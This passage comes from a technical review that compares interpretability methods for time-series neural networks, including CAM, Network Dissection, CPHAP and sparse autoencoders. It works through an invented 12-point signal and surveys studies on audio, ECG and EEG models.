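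Younis and colleagues then turn the graph into lists of numbers and train a separate classifier on them. The classifier's average rank over ten data sets was 3.5, ahead of a fully convolutional network at 4.0. On an electrocardiogram data set with two signals, accuracy was 0.90 when the network received both signals together and 0.78 when it received each one independently.

These figures are evidence that the patterns work as features for classification, not that they explain the original network. The new classifier bases its decisions on the patterns and their order, and it may rely on information that the convolutional network did not use. Younis and colleagues report no equivalent of the perturbation test, so their only evidence that the patterns describe the original network's channels is the extraction procedure.

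### Generating a series instead of extracting one

Periods taken from real data can show only what the data contain. Activation maximization, the technique behind the generated pictures that Gale and colleagues used, instead changes the input step by step to raise a chosen value in the network. Schlegel, Keim and Sutter (2024), in *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series*, adapted it to series with one signal. Their method, Sequence Dreaming, starts from a real series s and adjusts it to minimise

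$$\frac{|S_c(s) - S_c(T)|^2}{|S_c(T)|^2} + \lambda_\alpha \|s\|_\alpha^\alpha + \lambda_\beta \sum_t (s_{t+1} - s_t)^\beta + \frac{\lambda_{sm}}{m-1}\sum_t |s_{t+1} - s_t|$$

The first term moves the score S_c for class c toward a chosen target, S_c(T). The second keeps the values within a reasonable range. The last two penalise jumps between neighbouring points, and the final one also divides by the number of gaps between the m points so that the length of the series doesn't matter. Without such penalties, the search tends to find noise that produces a high score but doesn't resemble the data.

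Schlegel and colleagues tested this on FordA, a data set of engine recordings with 500 points each, using a ResNet that classified 95% of the test series correctly. They measured how far each generated series was from the training data with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average relative to how much the data vary in each direction. They computed it for both the network's activations and the series themselves.

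| | Farthest training series | Generated, aimed at the class centre |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, class 0 | 5.18 | 1.63 |
| Activations, class 1 | 4.61 | 1.32 |
| Series, class 0 | 55.5 | 123.5 million |
| Series, class 1 | 33.9 | 56.5 million |

The generated series produce activations typical of their class, but their values are unlike anything in the training data. The measured distance between their values and the training data is large partly because neighbouring points in an engine recording are strongly correlated, so the measure counts even a small departure from their usual relation as a very large deviation. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that the measure isn't well suited to comparing the series directly, and suggest that the network learned more abstract patterns than the recordings show. Another possible explanation is that the network simply gives normal-looking activations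 to inputs it would never meet, in which case the generated series reveal little about how it handles real engines.

Sequence Dreaming searches for inputs that raise class scores, but the same search could target a hidden channel and complement CPHAP's patterns. If CPHAP extracts a "W" for a channel and a search started from a flat line also produces a "W", the label is more credible. If the search instead produces a single sharp minimum, the other half of the "W" probably came from the gestures in the training data.

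## One signal read by all three methods

CAM, Network Dissection and CPHAP can all start from the same activations, so a small invented signal can show how their results differ. The signal has 12 time points, and an annotator has marked points 4 to 7 as a "spike". The last convolutional layer of a network with global average pooling (GAP) has two channels, A and B. Each channel has four nodes, each with a receptive field of six points.

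| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive field | 1–6 | 3–8 | 5–10 | 7–12 |
| Channel A | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both channels have an activation threshold of 2. For the class in question, the output weights are 2 for A and 0.1 for B.

### Three answers for twelve points

CAM multiplies each channel by its weight and adds the results at each node, which gives the map 0.1, 6, 0, 0.5 and a class score of 6.6. Channel B is more active than A, with a pooled value of 6 against 3, but its weight is so small that it adds only 0.6 to the score and barely shows in the map. For another class with the two weights swapped, the same activations would give the map 2, 0.3, 0, 10, and the peak would move from the second node to the fourth.

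Network Dissection ignores the class weights. The centres of the four receptive fields lie at 3.5, 5.5, 7.5 and 9.5. If each time point takes the value of the nearest centre, only points 5 and 6 exceed A's threshold. (Linear interpolation gives the same mask here.) These two points lie inside the four-point spike, so the IoU is 2/4, or 0.5, and A gets the label "spike". B's mask covers points 9 to 12, which don't overlap the spike, so B gets no label. If the annotator had also marked points 9 to 12 as a "plateau", B would have matched that concept with an IoU of 1.

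In practice, the overlap and union are each summed over a whole data set, which can greatly change the IoU. Suppose nine more recordings each contain a four-point spike and A stays below its threshold on all of them. The overlap is still 2 points, but the union grows from 4 to 40, so the IoU falls from 0.5 to 0.05, just above the cut-off of 0.04.

CPHAP returns the receptive fields of the highly active nodes, which are points 3 to 8 for A and 7 to 12 for B. It would then group these stretches with similar ones from other recordings. Neither channel gets a name, but B does get a description, which Network Dissection can't give it because nobody has labelled what it responds to.

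The CPHAP periods are longer than the dissection masks because they include every point that could have affected the node. Changing point 3 could change A's activation, even though it lies outside the dissection mask. But the full receptive field is a poor outline of a concept. B's period includes point 7, the last point of the spike, so its IoU with "spike" would be 1/9, or 0.11. Scoring CPHAP's periods against the annotation would therefore count B as a spike detector because of one shared point.

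Using one threshold for both methods is a simplification. Network Dissection keeps the top 0.5% of a channel's values and CPHAP the top 5%, so the Network Dissection threshold is normally higher. If the top 5% of A's values began at 2 and the top 0.5% at 4, A's value of 3 would count as active under CPHAP, but A would have no active region on this signal under Network Dissection. CAM has no threshold, so even B's weak activation at node 1 adds 0.1 to the score.

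### The differences side by side

| | CAM | Network Dissection | CPHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it explains | The score for one class on one input | What a channel responds to | What a channel responds to |
| Where it applies | The last convolutional layer, before GAP | Any convolutional layer | Any convolutional layer |
| Labels needed | Class labels, to train the network | Annotation masks for every concept | None beyond those used to train the network |
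| Activation threshold | None | Top 0.5% (2017) or top 1% (2020) | Top 5% |
| Way back to the input | Enlarges the map (upsampling) | Enlarges the map (upsampling) | Takes whole receptive fields |
| Output | Heat map | A word, with its IoU | An unnamed pattern |
| Result for the 12 points | 0.1, 6, 0, 0.5 | "Spike" for A, nothing for B | Points 3–8 for A, points 7–12 for B |

Cho and colleagues published a smaller table of this kind that also covers layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). According to their table, Network Dissection and CPHAP offer channel-specific analysis, but CAM and LRP do not.

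The CAM map adds the channels together, so it doesn't show what each one contributed. The ranking of class-specific units, which Zhou and colleagues included in the same paper, does analyse channels. It uses the output weights before the sum over channels, and in the example it puts A first. The ranking applies only to the last layer, and a person still has to work out what A detects. The entry for LRP describes only its standard use, since Cho and colleagues built a channel-specific version for their perturbation test.

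Their table also contrasts methods that describe an input "point by point" (CAM and LRP) with methods that describe a "sub-input" (Network Dissection and CPHAP). The two groups differ mostly in how they display results. The value of 6 in the example's class activation map depends on points 3 to 8, the same stretch that CPHAP returns for A. Network Dissection enlarges an activation map, as CAM does to make its heat map, and then applies a threshold to make its mask.

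### Time series that do have annotations

Cho and colleagues also argue that Network Dissection cannot be used on data sets without segmentation labels, "such as most time series data". The method does need these labels, but it is harder to judge whether most time series data lack them, because some of the most studied kinds of signal have labels that mark when each event begins and ends.

Speech is one of them. *A Survey of Recent DNN Architectures on the TIMIT Phone Recognition Task* (2018) describes 5.4 hours of recordings, containing 6,300 English sentences, in which people marked every phone (a single speech sound) by hand. *Explainable electrocardiogram interpretation using deep learning–based semantic segmentation* describes a network trained on 1,931 annotated electrocardiograms (heart recordings) to divide a signal into 20 classes of waveform and rhythm. Such a network could supply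 outlines for unannotated heart recordings, as the segmentation model did for photographs in the 2020 version of Network Dissection.

Sleep researchers often disagree when they mark spindles, short bursts of brain activity. Kaulen, Schwabedal and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced sleep spindle identification with neural networks*, note that even highly trained raters differ substantially from one another and from their own earlier markings. One project has responded by combining several raters' markings into a consensus. Such disagreement affects a channel's score. If a second annotator had marked the spike in the example at points 6 to 9 instead of 4 to 7, A's IoU would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, even though the channel's activations are the same.

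The 2017 settings would also need to change for some signals. The QRS complex, the sharp deflection in each heartbeat, lasts about a tenth of a second. At 75 beats a minute there is one every 0.8 seconds, so QRS complexes cover about 12.5% of a recording. Under the 2017 rules, a concept that covers 12.5% or more of the data cannot have a detector, however well a channel matches it. With CPHAP's 5% threshold, the maximum IoU would be 0.4.

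Sleep stages are worse, since one stage can fill a quarter of the night, which limits a channel's score to 0.02. Speech suits the original rules much better. The networks in the speech survey distinguish 48 phones, so the average phone covers about 2% of the time, and a channel could score up to 0.24 for it.

### What dissection found in sound

Wu, Lin and Weng (2024) extended dissection to audio in *AND* (Audio Network Dissection), but without time-stamped labels. They considered using models that detect when each sound occurs in a recording, but decided that these models recognise too few kinds of sound because their training data sets are small. This partly supports Cho and colleagues, since time-stamped labels exist but cover a narrow range of concepts.

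Their method works on whole clips. A captioning model describes each clip, and a text encoder scores how well every candidate concept fits each caption. The method assigns the neuron the concept whose scores best match the neuron's activations across the clips, much as in CLIP-Dissect. Separately, a language model summarises what the captions of the neuron's most activating clips have in common. Wu and colleagues then delete any point that also appears in the summary for the least activating clips, such as a remark that the sound is clear.

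Each neuron has only one activation value per clip, so the method doesn't use when the neuron fired. If the 12-point signal were a sound clip, channels A and B would both be compared with the same caption, although they fire at different times. The method could distinguish them only by using other clips in which one channel fires without the other.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on three versions of two transformers that classify 50 kinds of sound, such as "water drops" and "cow". In the output layer, where the correct label is known, the method labeled 100%, 76% and 58% of the neurons correctly, with the best result for the network that classified most accurately. This is an easy test, because training ties each output neuron to one of the concepts on the list.

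Wu and colleagues rated 120 hidden-layer neurons of one network themselves because crowd workers had given unsatisfactory results. The labels chosen from a list averaged 3.24 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the summaries averaged 3.49. The raters listened to five highly activating clips per neuron, so their ratings can't show whether a label is too broad. The ratings also come from the people who designed the method.

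Wu and colleagues' ablation experiment is more informative. For each of the 50 sounds, they removed the neurons whose description included that sound and measured how much the network's confidence fell for that sound and for the others. The table gives the averages for the network with the best labels.

| How the neurons were chosen | Neurons removed | Fall for the target sound | Fall for other sounds |
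|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3,000 | 13.52 | 13.48 |
| Label from the list of concepts | 3,317 | 7.18 | 7.41 |
| Terms taken from the summary | 2,808 | 10.73 | 6.83 |

Removing neurons by their label from the list hurt recognition of the target sound no more than recognition of the others. These labels are the closest counterpart to those of Network Dissection, and the test gave no evidence that they identify what the network relies on in its hidden layers, although the same network's output neurons were labelled perfectly. Choosing neurons by the terms in their summaries worked better, with a gap of 3.90 between the effect on the target sound and the effect on the rest. In a network whose hidden layers had trained without labels, the gap was only 0.10, so the summaries were of little use there.

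Wu and colleagues also removed neurons according to the adjectives in their summaries. Removing neurons described with basic terms such as "loud" or "high-pitched" reduced accuracy more than removing those described with more abstract terms such as "dramatic". They conclude that the networks classify sounds by combinations of simple acoustic features.

### Heart recordings

Recent work on heart signals mostly compares parts of a network with labels for a whole recording. In *CADENCE*, Duan, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that reads ten-second ECGs in tenth-of-a-second pieces. They compared its 768 dimensions, the counterpart of channels, with 8,192 features from a sparse autoencoder. For each recording, they kept only the highest value of each sparse feature and tested how well it separated recordings with a given diagnosis or waveform abnormality from those without.

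In the last layer, the best single dimension reached an average AUC of 0.78 for diagnoses and 0.83 for waveform abnormalities, where 0.5 is chance. The best sparse feature reached 0.88 and 0.90. So individual dimensions carry a good deal of information about the heart, though less than the features do. Part of the gap may come from selection, because Duan and colleagues picked the best candidate on the same recordings they used to score it. The best of 8,192 features is more likely to score well by luck than the best of 768 dimensions.

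Keeping only the maximum also removes the location. In the 12-point example, A would become 3 and B would become 5, and the fact that only A fired on the spike would be lost. Duan and colleagues plot where some features fire, including one that fires on premature beats, and the plots look convincing. But the scores would be the same if the feature fired elsewhere in the same recordings.

Duan and Qiu (2026), in *ECG-InterpBench*, avoided the selection problem by choosing each feature on training recordings and testing it on new patients. They compared features from six heart networks with 49 waveform measurements. In the final layers, the average correlation between a measurement and its best feature ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 depending on the network. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in a measurement.

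When Duan and Qiu repeated the experiment on a second collection of ECGs, they also retrained the autoencoders from different random starts. The matched features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29 to 0.38, where 1 would mean identical directions. A name for a sparse feature may therefore no longer apply after the autoencoder is retrained. Retraining the autoencoder doesn't change the channels, because they are part of the network itself.

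In *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters*, Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) kept the timing but used all the channels in the last three blocks of a convolutional network instead of a single channel. They sorted moments into 20 clusters by the channels' values at each moment, after scaling those values so that only their proportions mattered, not their overall strength. In the 12-point example, this would put nodes 1 and 4 in the same cluster because B alone is active at each, even though B is below the threshold at node 1.

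They then compared the clusters with the key points of the heartbeat. Three clusters fell on the start, the peak and the end of the T wave, the slower wave that follows the QRS complex. Another had 94% of its segments in the quiet interval between beats. The network was trained only on diagnoses, yet its internal activity follows the phases of the heartbeat, which nobody had labelled for it. The 94% is a precision, though, and high precision is easier to reach when the interval is long.

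To check that the clusters matter for the diagnosis, Boubekki and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the share of each recording that each cluster takes up. It got 87% of the labels right, compared with 86% for the original network, and its predictions matched that network's 93% of the time. Its recall was lower (0.60 compared with 0.68), so the clusters leave out some of what the network uses to find disease.

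The evidence for what single neurons detect in heart signals is mostly visual. *Deep ECG-Respiration Network (DeepER Net) for Recognizing Mental Stress* shows neurons that fire around QRS complexes and T waves but reports no score for the overlap.

### Sleep and brain recordings

Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on three networks that process electrical brain recordings (EEGs). They mention spindles among the events that matter to clinicians, but the concepts they tested were abnormality, age, sex and two kinds of medication, none of which marks a stretch of time. The recordings lasted 34 minutes on average, and most of the abnormal ones contained epileptic discharges, which are brief. A feature that detected only the discharges would be inactive for most of a recording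 labelled "abnormal".

Concepts such as age have no outline, so the researchers tested them by intervention. They took the features most closely aligned with a concept, replaced their values with the average for a different group, such as normal recordings, and checked whether other information survived. In some cases they could not suppress age without also damaging the information about abnormality, a kind of entanglement that overlap scores can't detect.

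*Spatio-Temporal Dynamics of Intrinsic Networks in Functional Magnetic Imaging Data* comes closer to dissection because its labels follow the signal over time. It compares single units of a recurrent network, which processes a signal step by step, with the sleep stages assigned during brain scans of 55 people. It reports that several units predicted wakefulness in every subject. The units' average absolute activity was 0.66 in both wakefulness and the lightest sleep, 0.46 in the next stage and 0.20 in the deepest. By this measure, the units separate deep sleep from the rest but hardly distinguish wakefulness from the lightest sleep.

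Network Dissection's mask would have missed much of this pattern because it keeps only a unit's highest values. These units range from −1 to 1 and stay near either extreme while the person is awake, so the mask would discard the moments near −1, which indicate wakefulness just as well as those near 1.
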